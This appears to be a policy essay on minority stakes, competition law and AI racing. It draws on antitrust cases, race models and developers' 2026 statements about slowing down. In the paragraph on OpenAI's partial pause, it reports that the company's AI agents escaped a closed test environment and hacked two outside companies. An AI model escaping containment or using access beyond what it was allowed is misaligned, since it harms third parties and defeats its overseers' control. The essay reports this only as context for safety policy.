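The German food delivery company Delivery Hero had both a minority stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo and a seat on Glovo's board. It bought 16% of Glovo in July 2018, without gaining control. Over the next four years, the two companies stopped competing in one area after another, until Delivery Hero took sole control in July 2022. The European Commission fined them €329 million, of which Delivery Hero's share was €223.3 million and Glovo's was €105.7 million, according to Taylor Wessing's *Two firsts for the EU Commission* (2025).

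Delivery Hero and Glovo's agreement not to hire each other's staff soon expanded to every category of worker. The Brussels Times' *Commission to fine two meal delivery companies for cartel behaviour* (2025) reports that Delivery Hero's shareholding and its presence on Glovo's board also made it easier for the companies to exchange information about capacity, costs and the organisation of deliveries. An EU source told the newspaper that this exchange could have led them to align their strategies. The companies also divided up national markets.

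Both companies admitted taking part and settled. It was the first time the Commission had punished the anticompetitive use of a minority stake in a competitor, according to its announcement, reprinted in Ingredients Insight's *Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million*. The case is strong evidence that a stake can help competitors form a cartel, but it cannot show how often this happens, because authorities do not publish decisions about the many minority shareholders who behave lawfully.

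The Delivery Hero case also shows that the profit channel and the information channel work differently. Delivery Hero's 16% stake gave it a modest reason to compete less hard against Glovo, but gave Glovo no reason to do the same. Dividing up countries required both companies to hold back, and they arranged this through contacts and agreements, so a calculation based on profit weights alone would have badly underestimated the harm.

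If AI developers made a similar agreement not to hire from each other, they would learn less from each other's work, because researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. This might slow the weaker developers down, but it would also slow the spread of safety methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have no known agreement of this kind.

### Texas v. BlackRock

Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that the three fund managers used their shares in competing coal companies to make them produce less. Thirteen states had joined the case by January 2025. In their complaint, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (2024), the states claim that coal producers had been responding to BlackRock's chief executive instead of to "the price signals of the free market".

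The three managers are among the largest shareholders in nine listed coal producers. Together they own about 25% to 34% of each of seven producers, and about 8% and 11% of the other two. In 2021, all three joined a climate initiative whose members committed to net zero emissions across their investments by 2050. According to the states, the managers then pressured the coal companies through public statements, private meetings and votes against directors.

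The states rely on the following changes between 2019 and 2022, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas set out in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025):

| Market | Change in price | Output of the listed companies | Output of private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal coal, burned mainly in power stations | +25.5% | −19.2% | Not given |
| Coal from the South Powder River Basin | +21.2% | −18.2% | +6.1% |

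The private companies faced the same rise in prices but did not have the three managers as major shareholders, and they dug more coal while the listed companies dug less. Still, listed and private mines may differ in debt, age and cost, and nobody has yet tested the comparison at trial. The managers also object to using 2019 as the starting year. Demand collapsed in 2020 because of the pandemic, and output rose if measured from that year. BlackRock blames the longer decline on falling demand from power stations, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

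On 1 August 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. He had to assume at that stage that the states' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the managers had done anything wrong. But he rejected their argument that the exception for passive investors in section 7 of the Clayton Act protected them. He held that an investor loses this protection if it purposely uses its shares to reduce competition, whether by voting or in some other way, even if it does not seek control or a seat on the board.

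He also added up the three managers' holdings and compared the total with du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes and nobody has alleged that they act jointly. A company that competes a little less hard because it owns part of a rival may not be "employing" its shares in the judge's sense. The ruling is therefore a greater threat to investors who speak up than to those who stay silent.

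Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and to follow "Passivity Commitments" for five years, which the Climate Litigation Database describes under *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024). Vanguard will not press any company to take a particular course to reduce carbon emissions. It also promised not to pressure companies by threatening to sell their shares, and this promise covers every company its American funds hold shares in, not just coal producers.

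BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case, which State Street called "baseless and without merit" (Insurance Journal, *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*, 2026). In March 2026 the two firms asked the judge to dismiss part of it, arguing that the effect on electricity bills is too far removed from their actions as investors. The states opposed the request in April. The Climate Litigation Database listed no decision by September 2026, and the case has not gone to trial. The claims about the coal market could continue even if the judge grants the request.

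The case matters for AI because the states allege that common owners harmed competition by making competitors slow down. The managers cited a danger to the public as their reason, but the US Department of Justice and the FTC still supported the states. Anyone who hopes shared owners will restrain AI developers wants something quite close to what Texas calls illegal.

Suppose a large fund owned shares in Google, Microsoft and Anthropic and voted against directors at all three until they agreed to delay their next models. On the judge's reading of section 7, the fund could hardly claim to be a passive investor. A demand for better safety reports would be easier to defend. The states argue that a coal company can realistically cut its emissions only by producing less coal. An AI developer, however, can often improve its testing and still sell as much as before. But if the fund knows that better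 testing takes three months, the difference between demanding it and demanding a delay is less clear.

Funds have reason to be careful even before a final judgment. In October 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that fund managers who join forces to influence companies could face more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*. The warning came in a report on an investor campaign that had put environmentally minded directors on ExxonMobil's board. The largest funds are therefore unlikely to lead a campaign for slower AI development.

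### What carries over to AI

The cases from other industries differ from the stakes in AI developers in who can influence decisions, what information passes between competitors, how many competitors there are, and what they compete over.

| Case | Votes or directors | Confidential information | Competitors | What they compete over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Votes | Little evidence | A few on each route | Price |
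| Cereal | Votes | Little evidence | Four large companies | Price |
| Drug start-ups | Investors control much of the funding | Investor sees both companies | Effect strongest with few | Research |
| Italian banks | Shared directors | Likely, through directors | Several lenders per borrower | Interest rates |
| Delivery Hero and Glovo | Place on the board | Yes | Varied by country | Customers and staff |
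| Coal | Votes | Alleged | Nine listed companies and private ones | Output |
| Google's stake in Anthropic | Neither | Through consultation and supply | At least four other developers | Mostly research |

Google doesn't need votes in Anthropic to compete less hard against it, because Google owns the shares itself and decides how hard to push Gemini. In the airline and cereal studies, a fund had to get its wishes through to managers who also worked for many other shareholders, which is the step sceptics doubt most. Google can skip that step, so the failure to find an effect in cereal is weak evidence against an effect at Google.

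Investors that own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic cannot appoint either company's board, but they could still behave like the investors in the drug study and refuse more money to whichever developer fell behind. That threat would have been serious for Anthropic in 2023. It is much weaker now that both developers can raise money elsewhere.

The evidence on confidential information is the most applicable to AI developers. In Italy and in the Delivery Hero case, competitors softened competition through people who knew both sides' plans. The cloud companies have no directors at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the information rights that FTC staff found in the partnerships could serve the same purpose. The effect is less certain than in banking, because a bank can quietly match a competitor's interest rate, while a developer that learns a competitor's launch date may try to launch first.

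The profit channel is weaker when there are more competitors. In the two-developer contest, everything Google gained came from Anthropic. If Google instead wins $100 million of profit from its competitors and only a third of it comes from Anthropic, Google loses about $4.5 million through its shares rather than $13.4 million, so it has less reason to hold back. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the effect on drug start-ups was confined to markets with few competitors and investors with larger stakes.

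Drug research also differs from AI research in how testing is regulated. A start-up cannot sell a drug until a regulator has accepted its trial results, so it cannot skip trials if it falls behind. AI developers decide for themselves how long to test most models. The drug study is therefore evidence that shared investors reduce duplicated research, but not that they would lead anyone to test more carefully. It also found that investors held back the laggard and not the leader. If the same happened in AI, the leading developer would feel less pressure from the developers behind it, but it would not have to slow down.

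Evidence that part-owners raise prices may even be misleading about racing, because higher prices could encourage it. If Google's stake led it to charge more for Gemini, and Anthropic could then charge more for Claude, each customer would be worth more and both companies would have more reason to spend on winning customers. In the two-developer contest, Google's stake reduced total spending on speed by 7%. A prize 7.7% larger would cancel that reduction. For a company that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, a price rise of 1.6% would enlarge the prize by that much, provided the company lost no customers. That rise is smaller than the lowest estimate from the airline study, so a stake could soften competition on price and leave the race as fast as before.

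## Whether more developers means more racing

If Barnett is right, a strict rule on strategic investment in 2019 could have left three frontier developers today instead of five. Economists have built several models of AI racing, most of them in 2026. In these models, whether fewer developers would race less depends on how one measures racing and on what makes a disaster more likely.

The contest between Google and Anthropic extends easily to more developers. Suppose N equal developers, none of which owns part of another, compete for the prize Π, still winning in proportion to what they spend on speed. The condition for a developer that spends x out of a total of X is then:

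Π × (X − x)/X² = 1

All the developers are equal, so x is X/N. This gives

X = Π(N − 1)/N and x = Π(N − 1)/N²

For a prize of $100 billion, the results are:

| Developers | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $22.2 billion | $66.7 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 4 | $18.8 billion | $75 billion | $6.3 billion |
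| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion | $4 billion |

Going from two developers to three raises total spending by a third but cuts each developer's spending by a ninth. Total spending is the better measure of danger if every developer could cause a disaster and is more likely to do so the faster it goes, and in that case a third developer makes things worse. If the danger depends mainly on the leading developer's pace, spending per developer is the better measure and a third developer helps slightly. Cutting the field from five developers to three would reduce total spending by a sixth but raise each remaining developer's spending by 39%.

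The figures in the table also depend on the prize staying the same. A third developer would probably bring prices down, which would make winning worth less. If lower prices reduced the prize by a quarter, total spending would return to $50 billion.

A weak third developer adds little to total speed. If it had to pay 50% more than the other two for the same speed, total speed would rise by 14%, compared with 33% if all three paid the same. If it had to pay twice as much, it would not compete. The number of developers therefore matters less than how many are close to the front.

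### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) that developers would take more risks if there were more of them. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, the AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

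Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the highest capability a team can have. How much it gains from winning depends on its enmity, e, which is 0 if it doesn't mind another team succeeding and 1 if it minds that as much as a disaster. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when safety is μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is

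1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. If μ and e are both 1, this is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. In a larger field each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to hurt it.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider minority stakes, but the formula can include them. A developer that owns 13.4% of a rival gets part of the benefit if the rival wins, so its enmity falls from 1 to about 0.87. If two developers each owned 13.4% of the other, the probability of disaster would fall from 50% to 42%. In this model, an extra developer adds more risk than stakes of this size remove. If there were a third developer that existed only because strategic investors paid for it, the probability would be about 62%, even if all three owned 13.4% of one another.

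The result changes when every team's capability is public, because the leader then cuts its safety just enough to keep the second team from trying to overtake it. If e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.9 runs a 10% risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk. More teams make the race more dangerous in this case because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader.

When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, so that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

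### Taking resources from safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

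They also find that companies expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, companies race even though they expect to lose. For example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of ruining every company, at a loss of $100 billion each, and otherwise earns the winner $100 billion. A company on its own would expect to lose $20 billion by building AGI, so it would not try. With three equal companies, one that drops out still expects to lose $60 billion, because the other two carry on. Staying in reduces that expected loss by about $13 billion, because the company has a one-in-three chance of winning if AGI turns out well, so it stays in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

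The critical size matters for minority stakes because strategic investors supply resources. In this model, giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI. When there are few companies, the extra resources can still reduce the risk of catastrophe because each company also does more safety work, but above the critical size, extra resources raise the risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that the best policy might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A cloud company that funds a new developer provides support but also adds a competitor.

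The effect of adding a developer also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly supported project could make the race safer if it put safety ahead of speed, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Competition can also lead developers to delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that several competition authorities have published reports on the market for AI models, but none has systematically examined how competition affects safety. They model two developers, each of which can release a new AI system now or spend a period testing it first.

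Suppose a safe system earns $1 billion in each period, an unsafe one costs its developer $3 billion, and each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe. If both developers release, they share the market. Releasing without testing loses $200 million on average, because the expected earnings are $700 million and the expected loss is $900 million. If testing finds every fault, the two developers would maximize their combined earnings by testing first.

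But a developer that releases first gains a lasting advantage, perhaps because its customers don't want to switch. Say it keeps 70% of the market instead of half. If later profits count double and both systems have a 60% chance of being safe, this advantage is worth 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $240 million. That exceeds the $200 million loss, so both developers release immediately.

If the first developer to release would keep only 60% of the market, its advantage is worth $120 million, and neither developer wants to release alone. But once one has released, the other can join at an average loss of only $100 million, because they share the market. Both may therefore release early only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

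The delay occurs because each developer can learn from its rival's release. If two systems are so similar that a fault in one implies a fault in the other, and testing is unreliable, each developer would rather let its rival release first and see what happens to the rival's customers. One or both may then wait even when releasing would increase their combined earnings.

The model assumes that a developer can stop the damage from an unsafe system by withdrawing it, so it fits ordinary product harm better than catastrophe. It also concerns release rather than development. A developer could hold back a product to learn from a rival while training the next one as fast as it can.

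### Whether two rivals can hold back together

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies "pace" if they advance only as fast as safety research.

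Let h be the risk of disaster while both companies race, a the rate at which a company's profit rises with its own capability, and b the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability rises. If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger for both companies, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing. If h is above (1 − g)a, a company would rather slow down temporarily even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer stable. Between these thresholds, both racing and pacing are possible, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. For example, if a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

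A real danger can make self-interested rivals slow down without government intervention. But they may still race if safety research is too far behind when they start, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can develop a stronger model internally for months before its rival finds out, it can build a larger lead by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases risk, but the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's modelled companies can threaten to start racing again. Some minority stakes come with information rights. A cloud company that gets advance notice of a developer's plans could spot an acceleration sooner, although the developer has no similar view of the cloud company's own models.

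Fudenberg and Koh study only two companies, so their results do not show what a third would do.

### Results for two, three and four developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of adding developers. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety and divides the rest between research on more capable models and serving customers. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability.

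Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The value of a month, V, is the fall in this hazard from one more month of delay. A racing developer accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a developer prefers earlier profits. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning it.

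The term Nr comes from shared hazard. If all N developers delay by a month, the hazard falls by V. If only one delays, the hazard falls by just V/N because the others carry on, but that developer still loses r by waiting. The second term comes from the contest, because a developer that delays alone falls behind its N − 1 rivals. If everyone delays together, nobody falls behind and the hazard falls by the full V, so the condition is only V ≥ r.

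For three developers, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay only if V is at least about 8.3%. Nr accounts for 0.75 percentage points of that threshold, and the contest accounts for the other 7.5. If V were 5%, no developer would wait alone, although all three would gain by waiting together.

| Developers | Lowest V they accept | Computing power for research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
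|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would put 50% of their computing power into research. The row for three racing developers therefore repeats his inputs, and only the other rows are results. The jump from 11% to 50% depends on those inputs too. Gan also tries a scenario in which racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe. A common rule lowers that probability to about 4%, a much smaller gain than in the main scenario.

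The two causes of racing reinforce each other. With both present, three developers face a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability would be 12% without the contest, and 33% if the contest remained but each developer counted all the hazard its research adds.

The effect of more developers depends on whether each one is assumed to add to the industry's total hazard. In the table, total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are, so a fourth developer reduces the hazard that each of the others causes. Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds its own fixed hazard. The lowest acceptable V is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each developer may put less into research as the field grows. The total danger still rises in all the cases he calculates, up to five developers, because something can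 go wrong in more places.

None of Gan's developers owns part of another. If Google held 13.4% of one of its two rivals, a share λ, its condition at the starting point would become

V ≥ (Nr + κ(N − 1 − λ)π)/(1 + λ)

If Google waited, its shares in that rival would recover part of what it lost to the rival, and a catastrophe would also destroy those shares. The lowest V Google would accept falls from 8.3% to 6.8%. The other two developers would still need 8.3%, at least until they adjusted to a slower Google.

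The benefit disappears if the third developer exists only because of Google's money. With two developers, Google would have accepted 5.0%, so adding a partly owned third makes it less willing to wait. Under the other assumption about hazard, Google would become slightly more willing to wait, going from 7.5% to 6.8%, while its original rival would become less willing, going from 7.5% to 8.3%. A stake that only changes who owns an existing developer should therefore slow the race a little, while a stake that creates a new developer probably speeds it up.

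Gan leaves out the revenue developers earn from customers while they race. This omission biases the analysis towards racing, because a real developer gives up some of that revenue when it moves computing power from customers to research.

### Reasons to want more developers

In the models described so far, safety is mainly a cost, but customers may reward it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls competition on safety a "race to the top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If a bank will only buy a model that doesn't leak its data, developers competing for the bank's business have more reason to prevent leaks than a single developer would.

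*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models part of this argument. In it, one AI developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the loss. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of its investment.

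Tsoy's main model only modestly supports having more developers, because the competition that improves safety in it is between the developer's customers. Tsoy also analyzes only everyday errors, not catastrophes. A travel agency can see that a chatbot gives bad advice, but it can hardly judge whether a developer might lose control of a future model. Competition may therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice while taking time away from other safety work.

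A lone developer would also face less scrutiny. With several developers, outsiders can compare their safety tests, and a worried employee can resign and take similar work elsewhere. If one company had all the leading models, a regulator would depend on it for much of the expertise needed to check its claims. Choi and colleagues warn that concentration can also spread faults, because one flaw could disrupt banks, hospitals and governments together if they all rely on a few models.

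A company without rivals may still release too soon. In Choi and colleagues' model, a monopolist waits as long as society would want only if its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is consumers' benefit from a safe system divided by the monopolist's profit. If a disaster would cost $90 billion and consumers gain twice as much as the monopolist earns, it would have to be liable for $30 billion. With less liability, it releases systems that are too risky. This would be recklessness rather than racing, and reducing the number of developers would not fix it.

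Foreign developers also weaken the case for a smaller domestic field. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American developers and policymakers feared losing the frontier to China if the United States slowed down alone.

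In the simple contest, removing one of three equal American developers cuts total spending on speed by 25% if they have no foreign rival. If an equally strong Chinese developer is also competing, the cut is only 11%.

Even a weaker Chinese developer could undo part of the slowdown. Suppose it has to pay 50% more than the Americans for the same speed, perhaps because it cannot buy the best chips. It would have no reason to compete for the prize against three American developers, but it would enter if there were only two, and total speed would then fall by 14% instead of 25%.

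Foreign competition therefore makes the number of American developers less important, but not irrelevant. It also doesn't necessarily force them to go at full speed. If Chinese developers are several months behind, an American leader could use some of that lead for testing, provided its American rivals did the same.

### What developers said and did in 2026

Developers' own statements in 2026 fit the definition of racing unusually well. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signatories, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one developer from slowing down alone.

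OpenAI did slow down on its own, at least in part. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. Yet in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major step towards AGI. A developer can pause training and still release models it has already trained, but customers and rivals would have seen little sign of a slowdown.

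That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Sam Altman told employees that the company might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

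In an essay published in mid-September, Amodei argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), he claimed that a slowdown would give safety research and testing another year or two. Altman publicly backed the idea and said that focusing more on safety would be worth the cost (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh note that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also expressed support.

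Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), one principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.

There are good reasons to discount some of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A leader can gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory audits. Bueno de Mesquita, however, suggests that companies may sincerely want rules for everyone because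 such rules relieve the pressure to neglect safety.

The models differ on how much one developer can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if a company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's scenario, if one of three developers almost stops its research, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three cut back as far as the first. OpenAI's pause was partial and temporary, so even on the optimistic view it gave rivals little reason to follow. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls, but it does not limit the speed of development.

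Most of these statements concern rivals in general, but Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, described a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". His account fits the models in which the danger comes more from two closely matched leaders than from the number of developers behind them.

If Barnett is right, a strict rule in 2019 could have kept both OpenAI and Anthropic from the frontier. That might have prevented the rivalry Coxon describes, though Google, Meta and xAI could have raced each other instead.

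## Whether competition law prevents developers from agreeing to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said that AI should advance more slowly. In the United States, an agreement between developers to slow down could be illegal, however good the reason for it.

Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust law discourages developers from working together on safety, even where a court would probably allow it. If he is right, the law on agreements may affect racing more than the law on minority stakes does. In Gan's model, likewise, a common rule reduces the danger far more than a 13.4% stake in one rival does.

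### Automatic illegality and case-by-case weighing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only when separate parties act together. A developer that decides alone to hold back a model for six months does not violate it, but two developers that agree on the same delay might.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, or automatically, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. In those cases the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the court will not listen to reasons for it. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could well see it as a limit on output, as Felstead (2026)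 explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

A court would probably apply the per se rule to an agreement to slow down, but this is not certain. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule to limits on televised college football, because teams cannot play without some common rules. Judges may also hesitate to apply it to arrangements they have little experience with, and no court has ruled on a pause in AI development. But the NCAA still lost under the rule of reason, and developers might too.

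The main obstacle to an agreement to slow down is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so a court could not excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition was unsafe.

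The usual argument for a joint pause is very similar. Each developer would test for longer if its rivals did too, but competition prevents it. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition, which the 1978 decision does not rule out. For example, a common test might show a bank which of two models is less likely to leak its data, giving both developers a reason to improve. This argument works well for shared safety standards but poorly for a joint delay, which does not help anyone choose between products.

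Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers still have to consider that it might not be, because customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause. The Department of Justice can also prosecute per se violations as crimes, though it seems unlikely to do so over a pause that developers announced publicly.

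If three developers held back new models for six months, and a court found that 20 million subscribers had each lost $3 a month in value, the total loss would be $360 million, or $1.08 billion after tripling. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the three developers. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX more than that for one month of computing. Damages of this size would not ruin a leading developer, though business customers might claim much more. Executives may worry more about years of litigation and the small chance of a criminal case than about the damages.

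EU law is somewhat more flexible. It also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and do not eliminate competition. In 1999 the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. A pause by every frontier developer would be less likely to meet the last condition, although the developers could still compete on the price of their existing models.

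### From a voluntary pause to a binding one

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed proposal for a pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it, and other developers would stop working on similar models after hearing of the result. They would resume once they had put adequate safety precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set this up, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

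| Version | What developers commit to | Risk under section 1 | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low | A developer that pauses alone falls behind |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any developer | Substantial, but easier to defend | Every major developer has to sign |
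| Pausing agreement | All sign one contract to test, notify each other and pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Developers need a way to catch cheating |
| Legal requirement | They obey a law that orders the pause | None | Congress has to pass it |

The features that would make a pause work also raise its legal risk. Developers would need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, a way to check on each other and penalties for cheating, and a plaintiff's lawyer could cite each of these as evidence of an agreement.

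Separate contracts with an auditor only partly solve this. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded several toymakers to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs. Each toymaker dealt only with the retailer but went along because the others were doing the same, and the court treated this as an agreement among the toymakers. An AI auditor would have a better motive, but the contracts would have the same structure. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would at least give developers a fair argument for the rule of reason.

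Developers could also slow down without any agreement, as the two rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Courts generally don't treat this as a conspiracy if the companies only react to what they observe of each other. But secrecy makes it harder to slow down this way, and if developers start exchanging private information to build trust, their conduct begins to look like an agreement.

Developers may also lobby together for a legal requirement to slow down. The Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July 2026 did something similar. Competition law therefore allows developers to seek a mandatory limit on the pace of development, but stops them from agreeing to impose one on themselves in the meantime.

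### The lawsuit over the September statements

Amodei knew about the legal problem when he published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between developers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). He thought that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

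On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under section 1. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite his remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Using the remark this way could discourage executives from raising legal doubts in public.

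The plaintiffs, like the defendants, claim to be defending safety. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but they argue that an agreement to slow down replaces each company's responsibility for its own product with "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer says that leaving safety to private deals between powerful companies could get everyone killed.

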